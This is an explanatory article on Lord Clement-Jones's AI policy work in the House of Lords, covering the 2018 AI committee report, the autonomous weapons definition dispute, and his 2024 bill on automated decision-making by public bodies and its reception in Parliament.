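# Lord Clement-Jones and AI policy in the House of Lords

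## The Lords committee on AI and its 2018 report

Tim Clement-Jones is a British lawyer and Liberal Democrat politician. He has sat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, since becoming a life peer (a member whose seat does not pass to an heir) in 1998. He chaired the old Liberal Party in the two years before it merged into the Liberal Democrats, spent nine years as company secretary and legal adviser to the retail group Kingfisher, and later ran the London office of the law firm DLA Piper. His party made him its Lords spokesman on digital matters in June 2017 and on science, innovation and technology in February 2023, a post he still held in June 2026 according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page. Three weeks after the 2017 appointment, he became chair of a new Lords committee on artificial intelligence, and AI has been his main subject since.

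The Lords can make a government explain itself and can slow legislation, but it cannot force a policy on ministers. Peers can amend bills, but the elected House of Commons can remove the amendments. Under the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949, the Commons can pass most of its own bills without the Lords' consent after about a year. A government stays in office by keeping the confidence of the Commons, so a defeat in the Lords delays its plans and may embarrass it.

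A peer who wants to change AI policy works mostly by persuasion. The most formal route is a select committee, a group of members of one House who take evidence on a subject and publish a report. By convention the government responds within about two months, but it need not follow the report. An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal group of MPs and peers who share an interest, with no official powers. A peer can also introduce a private member's bill, a proposed law without the government behind it. The bill must also pass the Commons, where ministers control most of the timetable, and few become law. Clement-Jones got one passed, the Live Music Act 2012, and in 2024 he introduced another on automated decisions by public bodies.

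### The APPG on AI and his declared interests

The All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) on AI predates the committee. It dates from January 2017, following a general meeting the year before, according to Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat* page. Clement-Jones has co-chaired it from the start, first with the Conservative MP Stephen Metcalfe and now with the Labour MP Allison Gardner. The group's 2026–27 brochure, *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), promises at least six evidence sessions a year, with reports, transcripts and videos. The witnesses in APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026) include Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. The group also calls itself the "only permanent, authoritative voice" on AI in Parliament, but this overstates its authority, since it cannot require a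 minister to reply.

Big Innovation Centre, a London think tank, has run the secretariat since 2017. The official register, as reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG* page, lists Barclays, Deloitte, PwC, KPMG, the law firm Olswang, BP and Oxford University as funders of that work in the first year. Companies remain involved through the advisory board, which for 2026–27 includes people from Meta, BT, Santander UK and Deloitte, alongside academics and two organisations that work on the risks of advanced AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Future of Life Institute.

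Big Innovation Centre advertises the group as "a unique opportunity for industry" and academics to take part in policymaking. Many APPGs do offer this opportunity, and it is the usual complaint about them. In 2022 the House of Commons Committee on Standards warned that commercial interests could gain improper access and influence through APPGs in general.

Clement-Jones has a commercial interest in AI policy. He was a partner at the law firm DLA Piper when he chaired the AI committee, and he declared this in the committee's report, along with his posts as chair of Ombudsman Services Limited and of the council of Queen Mary University of London. He now does paid advisory work on AI policy for DLA Piper, which he declares in debates. Law firms sell advice on regulation, so new rules bring them business. But this interest does not explain his record very well, because in 2018, while still a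 partner, he put his name to a report that advised against a new AI law.

### What the committee found

The House of Lords appointed the thirteen members of its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June 2017 and asked them to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. They received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December. They also visited the AI company DeepMind and took a lesson in programming a neural network, a type of layered software that learns from examples. Their report, *AI in the UK*, was published on 16 April 2018 with 74 conclusions and recommendations.

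The members were mostly interested in AI that performs particular tasks, such as reading a scan or sorting job applications. Their first session included Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligence (hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field), but they were not persuaded that the subject needed much of their time. They saw "little to no progress" towards machines with general intelligence, and they judged the real risks "far more mundane, yet still pressing". This part of the report has dated fastest, and in January 2026 Clement-Jones's own parliamentary group had the safe deployment of "increasingly general AI systems" on its agenda.

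The first of the mundane risks concerned data. Machine learning needs a great deal of it, and the members worried that a few large, mostly American companies were gathering more than anyone else could match. They asked the government and the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces competition law, to review this proactively. They also wanted public bodies to open more of their data to smaller firms. Some of it would be shared on agreed terms through arrangements called "data trusts", but the members noticed that the plans for these gave the people described in the data no say.

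The committee took its firmest line on explanation. It distinguished technical transparency, which lets an expert see how a system works, from explainability, which means the system can give reasons for its decisions. The committee accepted that full technical transparency might be impossible for some systems. But it thought it unacceptable to deploy any system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The use of deep neural networks that could not yet do this might have to be delayed. Taken literally, this standard would have kept much of machine learning out of hospitals and banks.

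The members worried that systems trained on unrepresentative data would repeat the prejudices of the past. They proposed a publicly funded competition, to open by spring 2019, to produce tools for auditing training data. They also wanted developers to come from a wider range of backgrounds.

The committee was more guarded about jobs. It called forecasts of losses and gains "inevitably speculative" and declined to choose one, but it expected retraining to become a lifelong need and asked industry to match the government's spending on its National Retraining Scheme. Neither the committee nor its witnesses could tell whether existing law would be adequate when an AI system that had kept learning after its release caused harm, so the committee asked the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, to investigate.

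### A code, and no new law

Witnesses disagreed about whether AI needed its own law, and the opponents had the more developed case. The Law Society of England and Wales thought it was too early to know where the regulatory gaps were. Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary, said that no single regime could sensibly apply to all AI. Jerry Fishenden, a visiting professor at the University of Surrey, said that if the law covered only "AI" software, some companies would stop calling their software AI.

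On the other side, the Foundation for Responsible Robotics wanted immediate action to prevent injustice, and the law firm Bristows argued that regulation could build public trust, as it had in aviation. But few witnesses could tell the committee what a new law should contain.

The committee concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and that existing regulators were "best placed" to consider what each sector needed. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, had asked for a dedicated oversight body, but the committee did not take up the idea. When Clement-Jones opened the Lords debate on the report that November, he told the House, "We did not suggest any new regulatory body for AI" (Parallel Parliament, 2018). The phrase "at this stage" left room for later regulation, and Clement-Jones has since called for binding law.

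In place of a statute the committee proposed a voluntary code for companies and public bodies, built on five principles:

1. AI should serve the common good and benefit humanity.
2. It should be intelligible and fair.
3. Nobody should use it to weaken the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities.
4. All citizens have a right to the education they need to flourish alongside it.
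5. No AI should ever have the autonomous power "to hurt, destroy or deceive" people.

The new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, would draw up the code. The centre or a similar organisation could then check on those who signed it and, in serious cases, withdraw its seal of approval. The members thought the code could in time become the basis for legislation.

The committee heard the main objection to this plan in its own evidence. Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia struggled to answer when asked how the company made sure its staff followed its ethical principles. Mike Lynch, a software entrepreneur, said that voluntary measures could not work while people still disagreed about what was acceptable, and that legislation was necessary. The committee recorded both exchanges, warned against "a meaningless box-ticking exercise", and recommended the voluntary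 code anyway. It is hard to see what else it could have proposed in 2018, with so little agreement about what a law should contain, but a company that ignored the code would have lost only a badge.

### The government's answer

Ministers published their reply on 28 June 2018. In a covering letter, the two ministers responsible, Gyimah and James (2018), told Clement-Jones they were "reassured" that his committee's recommendations aligned with the government's own work. The government and the committee clearly agreed on regulation. In the *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (UK Government, 2018), ministers accepted that there should be no blanket AI law and promised £10 million to help existing regulators adapt.

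The government was less accommodating about recommendations that would have committed public money. The committee asked it to reserve part of a £2.5 billion public investment fund for small AI companies. It refused to set aside a share for one sector because the fund was open to all.

They resisted the strict rule on explanation too. The health department pointed out that many of the most promising diagnostic tools relied on deep learning, and that too much emphasis on transparency could deny patients useful care. It preferred partial explanations, such as showing how much weight an algorithm gives each input. This is reasonable for diagnosis, since doctors can check a tool's accuracy against what happens to the patient. It works less well for decisions about benefits or visas, where there may be no later outcome to check and the person needs reasons in order to appeal.

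When the Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018, Clement-Jones called the government's reply "a mixed scorecard". He gave ministers credit for the ethics centre and their commitment to retraining, but complained that the education department had been "defensive" about apprenticeships and skills shortages.

Google, which already owned DeepMind, had also just announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health business, a current example of what worried the committee about data. Lord Hollick, a Labour member of the committee, recalled that when members visited DeepMind, they heard that Google had undertaken to leave the business where it was. The business had used 1.6 million patient records from the Royal Free Hospital, under a deal that the Information Commissioner found in breach of data protection law.

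The committee's recommendations had mixed results. Successive governments left AI to existing regulators, as the committee had advised, but ministers were already moving in that direction, so it can claim only part of the credit. Its call to examine data monopolies also had some effect. The competition authority set up a technology team, and in 2024 Parliament gave the authority new powers over the largest digital firms, though for reasons that went well beyond the Lords report. The reserved fund for AI companies was never created.

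Ministers passed the committee's proposed AI code to the ethics centre without promising to adopt it. In May 2019 the UK signed up to AI principles from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, which covered much of the same ground. The committee had also wanted a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree a common ethical framework. Ministers replied with a list of new institutions and funding but did not commit to a summit. The UK hosted one at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but it was about the safety of the most advanced models, a subject the committee had largely set aside.

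### The 2020 follow-up

A Lords committee of this kind ceases to exist once it has reported, so the Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's other committees, held a one-off inquiry to follow up the AI committee's recommendations. It published *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* in December 2020. According to Wiggin's *Government publishes response to House of Lords Liaison Committee Report*, the inquiry's main conclusions were that the government needed to coordinate its AI policy better and that there had been enough debate about what AI ethics should be. Technology's Legal Edge's *No Room for Complacency* (2021), a post on DLA Piper's technology blog, quotes the call for ministers now to "lead the way on making ethical AI a reality".

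The peers again warned against rules that cut across sectors and asked each regulator to look for gaps in its own field, according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *UK Government non-committal on Select Committee's recommendations regarding AI*. The government replied on 22 February 2021 with its *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which opened with a letter to Clement-Jones that accepted the warning about complacency. Slaughter and May called the response as a whole "non-committal".

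### Autonomous weapons

The 2018 committee disagreed most sharply with the government over the definition of an autonomous weapon. The Ministry of Defence counted a weapon as autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Most of the other governments the committee looked at used the simpler test of whether a weapon could select and attack a target without human intervention. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor at Sheffield, told the committee that the British threshold was so high as to be meaningless.

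The ministry had said that the UK possessed no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Under its own definition, that promise excluded almost nothing an engineer could build. *Shifting definitions* (2018), a paper by Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, made this criticism at length, arguing that such statements could "appear progressive" without restraining the development of increasingly autonomous weapons.

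The committee wanted a panel of military and AI experts to bring the definition into line with other countries' definitions within eight months. The ministry replied about two weeks later, on 1 May 2018, that it had no plans to change the definition and that experts at the United Nations were still discussing the matter (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2018).

In the November debate, Clement-Jones called the government's position "deeply worrying". Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, had lost patience with the UN talks, which were about to enter a fourth year. He told the House that "the time for discussion is over", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018).

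The Lords tried again in 2023 with a committee on AI in weapon systems, on which Clement-Jones sat. In the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (February 2024), ministers again declined to adopt an official definition. That April, a defence minister told the Lords that states which ignore international law could use a definition to constrain those that respect it, a better argument than the earlier one about waiting for the UN. The minister rejected the committee's call for a swift international agreement on such weapons for the same reason, saying it would be "a gift to our adversaries", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024).

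The minister's argument has some force against a treaty that rivals would sign and then break, but much less against the committee's modest request in 2018 that Britain define "autonomous" roughly as its allies do.

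## The 2024 Bill on automated decisions by public bodies

On 9 September 2024 Clement-Jones introduced the Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill, a private member's bill. It would require public bodies to assess these systems before using them, publish details of them, and explain to people how and why a decision came about. In 2018 the Lords committee that Clement-Jones chaired had hoped that a voluntary code would make automated decisions intelligible to the people they affected. The bill would make part of that aim a legal requirement, for public bodies only.

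He had been working towards the Bill for three years. In July 2021 he endorsed a Big Brother Watch report on council algorithms and called for a public register, published impact assessments and regular audits. That November he introduced an earlier version, described in Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithm Bill [HL] 2021-22* (2021), which would also have created a minister for standards in algorithm use. It got no further than its formal introduction.

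### The cases behind the Bill

Clement-Jones argued for the Bill on 13 December 2024, when the Lords debated its principles. In the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2024), he lists systems that had gone wrong. All of them were real, but some of the stories are more complicated than he suggested.

The best known case was the exam grading of 2020. Pupils could not sit exams because of the pandemic, so schools submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked them within each grade. Exam boards then standardised the results with an algorithm. The algorithm lowered around 40 per cent of A-level grades, according to Schools Week (2020). After an outcry, the government used the schools' grades instead.

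Clement-Jones said that students from lower-income areas in particular had unfairly missed out on university places. The evidence for this is thin. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reported that standardisation cut the share of entries at grade C or above by 10 percentage points for the poorest students and 8 for the richest. But *Annex Q* (2020), from the exams regulator Ofqual, reported that richer students lost more at A and A*. Ofqual denied that the model was biased, though it was defending its own work. Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer, made a better objection in the same debate, that the algorithm changed people's grades because of how earlier, similar candidates had done.

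The Home Office's visa tool sorted applications into green, amber and red, partly by nationality. The campaigners who sued over it said that officials refused more applicants from red-rated countries, and that those refusals then helped to keep the countries on the red list, as BBC News' *Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions* explains. Clement-Jones told the Lords that the algorithm had been "discovered" to contain entrenched racism, but this was the campaigners' allegation. The Home Office rejected their description of the tool as "speedy boarding for white people". It withdrew the tool in August 2020, before the hearing, according to Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*, so no court ruled on the allegation.

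Durham Police's Harm Assessment Risk Tool rated arrested people's risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. Someone with a medium rating could go on a rehabilitation programme and avoid a charge, but someone with a high rating could not. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* found that the force used the tool on 12,200 people between 2016 and 2021. The tool relied partly on commercial postcode profiles with names such as "Crowded Kaleidoscope".

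Fair Trials, a criminal justice campaign group, compares the tool's 53.8 per cent accuracy to flipping a coin. The comparison is unfair because the tool had to choose between three categories, and *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reported that it did slightly better overall than experienced custody sergeants. The tool's use of postcodes is harder to defend. Durham said it dropped the tool because of the resources needed to keep the model within ethical and legal oversight. Both supporters and critics of the Bill could use that reason.

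Clement-Jones took his figures on benefits from Big Brother Watch (2021). He told the Lords that councils secretly gave 540,000 benefit applicants fraud risk scores, that commercial algorithms used data on 1.6 million people in social housing to predict who would not pay their rent, and that other tools profiled more than 250,000 people for risks such as abuse or homelessness. He quoted the group accurately, but the numbers are estimates. The first is the number of housing-benefit recipients in areas where councils used the scoring, and the second comes from a supplier's marketing material. The figures were also three years old when he spoke, and about 30 councils had already dropped the fraud scoring when the group published them.

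The data protection regulator had looked at similar tools in 11 councils. Bonner (2023), its deputy commissioner, reported no evidence of harm or financial loss to claimants, and said that staff were meaningfully involved before any final decision on benefits. Clement-Jones did not mention these findings in the debate. They are a serious point against his argument, though Bonner says the inquiry consulted suppliers, councils and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), and does not list any claimants.

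His last figure, that a DWP algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 housing-benefit claimants, was probably too low. It appeared in The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The department had adopted the tool after a pilot in which 64 per cent of the high-risk cases involved a wrong payment, but over the next three years the share was between 34 and 37 per cent. Big Brother Watch's *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon* puts the number of correctly paid people flagged at almost 380,000, and says that 200,000 is only the excess over what the department had expected. The reviews saved £2.71 for every pound spent on them in 2021–22, but a claimant who does not send in the papers on time can lose the benefit even if the original payment was right.

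### The backers and the March 2024 amendment

Clement-Jones thanked three organisations for their evidence. Big Brother Watch supplied the benefits investigations. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, keeps its own register of automated systems in government. He used its count of more than 55 in October 2023 to show how few had been recorded under the official transparency standard, the ATRS. He took the argument that safeguards on automated decisions existed only in data protection law from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI.

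In February 2024 Clement-Jones tabled a similar amendment to the Conservative government's data protection bill. JUSTICE, a law reform and human rights organisation, and Public Law Project urged peers to support it in a March briefing, *Safe, Responsible and Transparent Automated Decision Making in the Public Sector* (2024). Some of the briefing's sentences appear almost word for word in his December speech. Peers have few staff and often rely on campaigners' material, which may explain why an allegation about the visa tool was presented as a discovery.

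The amendment, printed in the UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, would have required public bodies to have "due regard" to ensuring that their automated systems were responsible and did as little harm as possible. JUSTICE and the Public Law Project compared this to public bodies' existing duty to consider equality. Before using or buying a system, each body would also have had to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a written account of the system's risks, benefits and possible bias.

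In some respects the amendment went further than the Bill that followed. Its general duty applied to any system a public body used, however old. It also covered private contractors carrying out public functions, and it required outsiders to check the impact assessments themselves. But the amendment lapsed when the data protection bill fell before the 2024 general election.

### The Canadian model

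Clement-Jones told the Lords that his Bill was based on a Canadian directive that was "now well under way and is perfectly practical". Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, is an internal rule, not a statute. About 97 federal institutions must follow it, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

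A department starts by completing the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it. The score puts the system at one of four levels. Under the government's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, level I is for decisions with little or no impact and level IV is for those with very high and often irreversible effects. A level I system needs no expert review, but at level IV the department must normally consult at least two experts, a person must make the final decision, and the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee in charge of federal administration, must approve the system.

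The Bill borrows a good deal from this, including the statement of purpose and the definition of an automated system as technology that "either assists or replaces" human judgement. But it leaves out the four levels. On its face, a tool for sorting parking permits would need the same paperwork as one that helps to decide who gets housing. Ministers could have made the paperwork more proportionate through regulations, since the Bill requires them to match oversight to risk.

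Baroness Lane-Fox, a crossbench peer who chairs the design panel for the government's digital centre, told the House she understood that Canada had found implementation "very heavy and difficult". If she was right, a version without the levels would probably be even more burdensome. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) also describes repeated revisions to the process's criteria and scoring, though agencies as varied as the veterans' department and the Mounted Police have used it.

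Schedule 1 of the Bill sets out principles for staff who oversee automated systems. They follow the OECD's AI principles, as revised in May 2024, almost word for word and use the same five headings: inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability.

The OECD wrote these as non-binding principles for the organisations and people who build and run AI. The schedule makes them a legal duty for individual public employees, a use they suit poorly. A benefits officer would have to oversee a scoring tool under principles that mention protecting natural environments and addressing disinformation. It is unclear how anyone could tell whether the officer had complied.

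### What the clauses require

The printed text, UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, has twelve clauses. Under Clause 2, the Bill covers any tool or statistical model that a public authority uses to "inform, recommend or make" an administrative decision about a service user. This scope is wider than that of the Article 22 safeguards in data protection law, which concern decisions made solely by automated means. The Bill uses the Equality Act 2010's definition of a public authority, which includes councils, police forces and the NHS as well as government departments.

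Clause 2 also exempts national security systems, systems in test environments, and systems that merely apply a formula which staff could otherwise work out by hand and fully understand. *Lords seek bill to regulate automated decision making by government* (Horton, 2024) reports that Clement-Jones cited the Post Office scandal when he launched the Bill. The Post Office had prosecuted branch managers over shortfalls that its Horizon software had wrongly recorded. But a lawyer could have argued that the last exemption covered Horizon, because it was accounting software and only did arithmetic.

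Clause 3 requires an impact assessment before deployment. Ministers would decide its form, but it would have to include outside scrutiny of the system's accuracy and a check for bias. The authority would have to publish the assessment within 30 days of knowing the results and update it whenever the system's functions or scope changed. Clause 4 requires a transparency record before the system is used or procured. This would describe the system, its technical specifications, the reasons for using it and the human oversight. Both clauses exempt tools that only help to form policy and do not largely determine it.

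Clause 5 requires the authority, by the time a system goes into use, to put a notice on a public register and arrange to give affected people a "meaningful and personalised explanation" of decisions. This is close to what the 2018 committee asked for. The authority must also monitor results, check that its data are accurate and up to date, and arrange regular audits.

Clause 6 requires staff who make the final decision to have the authority and competence to challenge the software. Clause 7 requires systems to keep logs, normally for at least five years. Where the software only makes recommendations, the logs must record whether the final decision followed them.

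Clause 8 bans the use of any system that the authority cannot properly assess or monitor, whether the obstacle is technical, contractual or related to intellectual property. Under the Bill, authorities "should" also require suppliers to disclose test results and, on request, submit systems to the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Clause 9 requires ministers to ensure that people can challenge automated decisions, or get redress for them, through an independent dispute resolution service.

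The details of clauses 3, 4 and 5 depend on regulations that ministers write and both Houses approve. The Bill sets no deadline for writing them, so a reluctant government could leave the main duties incomplete.

### A council buys a fraud-scoring tool

Suppose an English council decides, a year after the Bill becomes law, to buy a tool that scores housing-benefit claims for fraud risk. According to Big Brother Watch, existing tools compare each claim with past fraudulent ones, using details such as age, gender, number of children and postcode, and the supplier keeps the weights secret. Staff may ask only for copies of documents if the score is low, but may want originals and make a home visit if it is high. Officers can sometimes raise a score but cannot lower it.

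Before buying the tool, the council would have to complete its transparency record and explain why it wanted the tool. It would also need to read the contract carefully, because clause 8 would forbid it to use the tool if the supplier did not disclose enough for the council to check individual scores. Suppliers that rely on secret weights would have to disclose more or lose the sale.

The council would complete its impact assessment before deployment. Someone outside the council would have to examine the tool's accuracy, and the bias check should test whether postcodes were acting as a stand-in for ethnicity. Publication can come up to 30 days later, so scoring could start before residents could read any of this. The council would also have to train its staff and let them reject a score, so it would have to drop the rule that they can only raise one.

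Once the tool was running, the council would have to track how many flagged claims turned out to be wrong. This should catch a fall in accuracy like that of the DWP's tool. But clause 5 does not require the council to publish what it finds, and the DWP's figures came out only through freedom of information requests. If the logs showed that officers followed the score every time, an auditor could reasonably ask whether they were using their own judgement.

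Under the Bill, a claimant whom the tool wrongly marked as high risk would be better placed than people are now. They could find the tool on the public register, get a personal explanation, and take the matter to an officer with the power to overrule the score. Big Brother Watch quotes a woman in Brent who had to make a formal request for her data to learn that her council had rated her a medium fraud risk. An assessor had already taken her through her bank statements line by line.

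The right to independent dispute resolution is less secure. Clause 9 covers decisions "made by" a system, while clause 2 also covers decisions that a system only informs. In this example, an officer decides the claim, and the tool affects how closely the officer examines it. The council could therefore argue that the claimant can't take the decision to the dispute resolution service. A few extra words in clause 9 would have settled this, but no peer tabled an amendment to the Bill.

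### Gaps in the text

The Bill applies only to systems that an authority develops or procures from six months after it becomes law. That leaves out every case Clement-Jones used to justify it, because the exam, visa and Durham tools were no longer used and the remaining benefits tools were already in place. A council could avoid all the new duties by keeping its old software, which would give it a reason not to replace a bad tool. Canada also has a cut-off date but, unlike the Bill, it treats an old system as new once a department significantly modifies it.

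The Bill also extends only to England and Wales, so a council in Glasgow could buy a fraud-scoring tool and owe its claimants nothing under the Bill. The Bill fully exempts national security systems but does not define national security. Canada also exempts these systems from its directive on automated decision-making, but its government advises departments to follow as much of the directive as they safely can, and says that some could still publish an impact assessment.

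Enforcement is the Bill's weakest part. The Bill names no regulator to check that authorities comply and sets no penalty if they do not. A council that skipped its impact assessment would be breaking the law, but a claimant might have to ask a court to review whether the council had acted lawfully (judicial review), which few people on housing benefit could afford. Canada's directive is only an internal rule, but it sets out consequences for both departments and individual officials.

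## How Parliament received the Bill, 2024 to 2026

The House of Lords debated the Bill's principles for 52 minutes at its second reading on Friday 13 December 2024. All five backbench speakers were sympathetic. The Conservative front bench agreed with the Bill's aims but disliked its drafting, and the Labour government thought the Bill unnecessary. Nobody tabled an amendment, so on 20 January 2025 the House dropped the committee stage, when peers would normally go through a bill clause by clause. Peers passed the Bill on 7 February and sent it to the Commons exactly as Clement-Jones had introduced it.

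This was a weaker endorsement than it sounds, because peers rarely vote down private members' bills, and ministers have little reason to fight one in the Lords when they can let it run out of time in the Commons. A bill that arrives from the Lords needs an MP to take it up, and apparently none did. Westminster Brief's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, a tracking page, lists dates for every Lords stage but none for a first reading in the Commons.

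The parliamentary session ended on 29 April 2026 (official record in Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 29th April 2026*, 2026), and the Bill lapsed with it. Unlike some government bills, private members' bills cannot carry over into the next session. UK Parliament lists this one under the 2024–26 session only, whereas the Armed Forces Bill, which did carry over, appears under both sessions in UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Bills*.

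Clement-Jones does not appear to have reintroduced the Bill since the new session began in May 2026. In June 2026 Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL] 2024-26* still described it as "currently before Parliament", but the page was well out of date, since the latest event it listed was the first reading in September 2024.

### The government's case

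Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a junior technology minister, told the Lords that the government had "reservations" about the Bill. She said the ATRS, the government's template for publishing details of algorithmic tools, was already mandatory for departments, and data protection law already gave people safeguards against automated decisions. Clement-Jones replied that she had given the word "reservations" a new meaning by rejecting almost everything in the Bill.

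Ministers had made the ATRS mandatory through government policy rather than legislation "in the first instance", so that officials could test and revise it. According to Parallel Parliament, the previous government had given a similar reason when a peer asked about putting transparency duties into law, saying that the standard was still evolving. That was a sensible reason to wait when the standard first appeared in 2021, but it is less convincing now that the template has reached its fourth version.

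Jones also argued that a completed ATRS record overlapped "considerably" with an algorithmic impact assessment, because it covers the tool's risks and whether an algorithm was necessary. But departments describe their own tools in ATRS records. The Bill would also have required outside scrutiny of a tool's accuracy and a check for bias, neither of which the ATRS requires.

Her point about data protection was sound but limited. The law gave people the right to know about a significant decision made solely by software, to contest it and to have a human review it. In *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*, a letter to the Conservative spokesman, Jones (2025) added that the reviewer should have the authority to correct a wrong outcome. Anyone who thought an organisation had broken the rules could complain to the Information Commissioner, who can impose large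 penalties.

Officials made the final decision in most of the cases Clement-Jones had described, including the council fraud scores and the Durham police tool, so the safeguards for solely automated decisions would not normally have helped the people affected. Baroness Freeman of Steventon, a crossbencher, praised the Bill for also covering tools that only support a decision. She had overseen software that helps cancer patients and their doctors choose a treatment. It came under medical device rules, so her team had to show that it worked, and she did not think the law required the same of tools used in financial or judicial decisions.

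Clement-Jones accused the government of "a dangerous confidence" and warned that it could lose public trust, as the NHS had when 3.3 million people opted out of sharing their data. At third reading, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2025), he said the ATRS had no impact assessments, no requirement for human oversight, no transparency register and no ban on systems that nobody could scrutinise. It also did not cover councils or the police.

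### Counting the transparency records

The number of published records is a fair test of the government's claim that it did not need a law. Clement-Jones and Lord Leong, a government whip, gave the Lords the first two figures below. The rest come from the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), the article *Designing transparency for government AI* on the OECD's AI website, and an independent count in Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*.

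| Date | ATRS records |
|---|---|
| 13 December 2024 (second reading) | 9 |
| 7 February 2025 (third reading) | about 33 |
| 8 May 2025 | 59 |
| April 2026 | 125 |
| August 2026 | 136 |

The mandate had been in force for ten months when Jones told peers that it was working, but it had produced very little. Departments published 14 records four days after the debate and another 10 at the end of January. Lord Leong admitted that progress had been slow "for some time".

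Clement-Jones was right about the state of the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2024, but the policy has since produced far more records than he seemed to expect, without a statute requiring them. By the end of 2025, departments had published a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025, though this did not include the public bodies attached to them.

It is harder to say how much is still missing, because each organisation decides which of its tools qualify. When an MP or peer asked in January 2026 how many AI tools were in live use across central government, the minister gave no total (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). Ministers have also given inconsistent counts of the records. One reported more than 70 in July 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025), and another reported "over 36" that November (Parallel Parliament).

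The records also vary widely in importance. The official repository, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, lists a heat pump calculator and a tide predictor alongside a tool that looks for anomalies in VAT returns and one that picks out messages from Universal Credit claimants who may be at risk of harm.

Clement-Jones was right that the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is not mandatory for councils and the police. Lord Leong told the House that the mandate included local authorities, but a minister said in an answer in February 2026 that the ATRS is only recommended outside central departments and their relevant public bodies (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*). Camden Council has voluntarily published a record for the software it uses to spot tenants falling behind on rent.

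Some of his other criticisms were less accurate. In December he said that the ATRS "remains voluntary", which was no longer true of departments, though they face no legal penalty for ignoring the standard. The records do go on a kind of public register. His point about human oversight was stronger, since the template has a place to describe a tool's oversight but does not require any, so a department could comply by writing that there was none.

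### The Conservative objections

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI until the 2024 election, criticised the Bill for the Conservatives at second reading. The Earl of Effingham repeated most of his criticisms eight weeks later. Some of them do not match the text of the Bill as printed by UK Parliament.

Both peers said that the word "algorithmic" in clause 2(1) was so broad that it could cover processes unrelated to computers. But Schedule 2 limits the Bill to technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement. That is still very broad, and might include a spreadsheet. The Conservatives preferred the definition of AI in their own 2023 white paper, which focuses on autonomous and adaptive systems. That definition would probably have excluded the 2020 exam algorithm, which applied a fixed statistical method.

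They also said that clause 3(3) would require a new assessment for every update, and that systems "often change daily". But the clause requires an authority to update its assessment only when the system's functionality or scope changes, so a routine security fix would not count. Camrose wanted to limit the duty to significant changes, which the wording already partly does. The clause leaves unclear whether retraining a model on new data changes its functionality, and this could matter a good deal to an authority whose supplier retrains often.

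The two peers who objected to assessment before purchase wrongly cited clause 2(1), which does not mention assessments. Clause 3(1) requires an assessment before deployment, and clause 4(1) requires a transparency record before an authority uses or buys a system. The peers were right that the Bill exempts only test environments, so it would cover a pilot running on real cases. But someone can lose their benefits through such a pilot just as they can through a finished system, so it seems reasonable to assess the pilot first.

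The Conservatives' complaint that the Bill was too prescriptive is fairer. A small district council would have the same fixed periods for publishing assessments and keeping logs as the Home Office. The Conservatives suggested that public bodies should instead have "due regard" to the white paper's five principles, such as fairness and accountability, and decide how to meet them. This would be cheaper, but a body could satisfy it with very little evidence. Clement-Jones had used the same phrase in his amendment of February 2024, when Camrose was the minister, but combined it with compulsory impact assessments.

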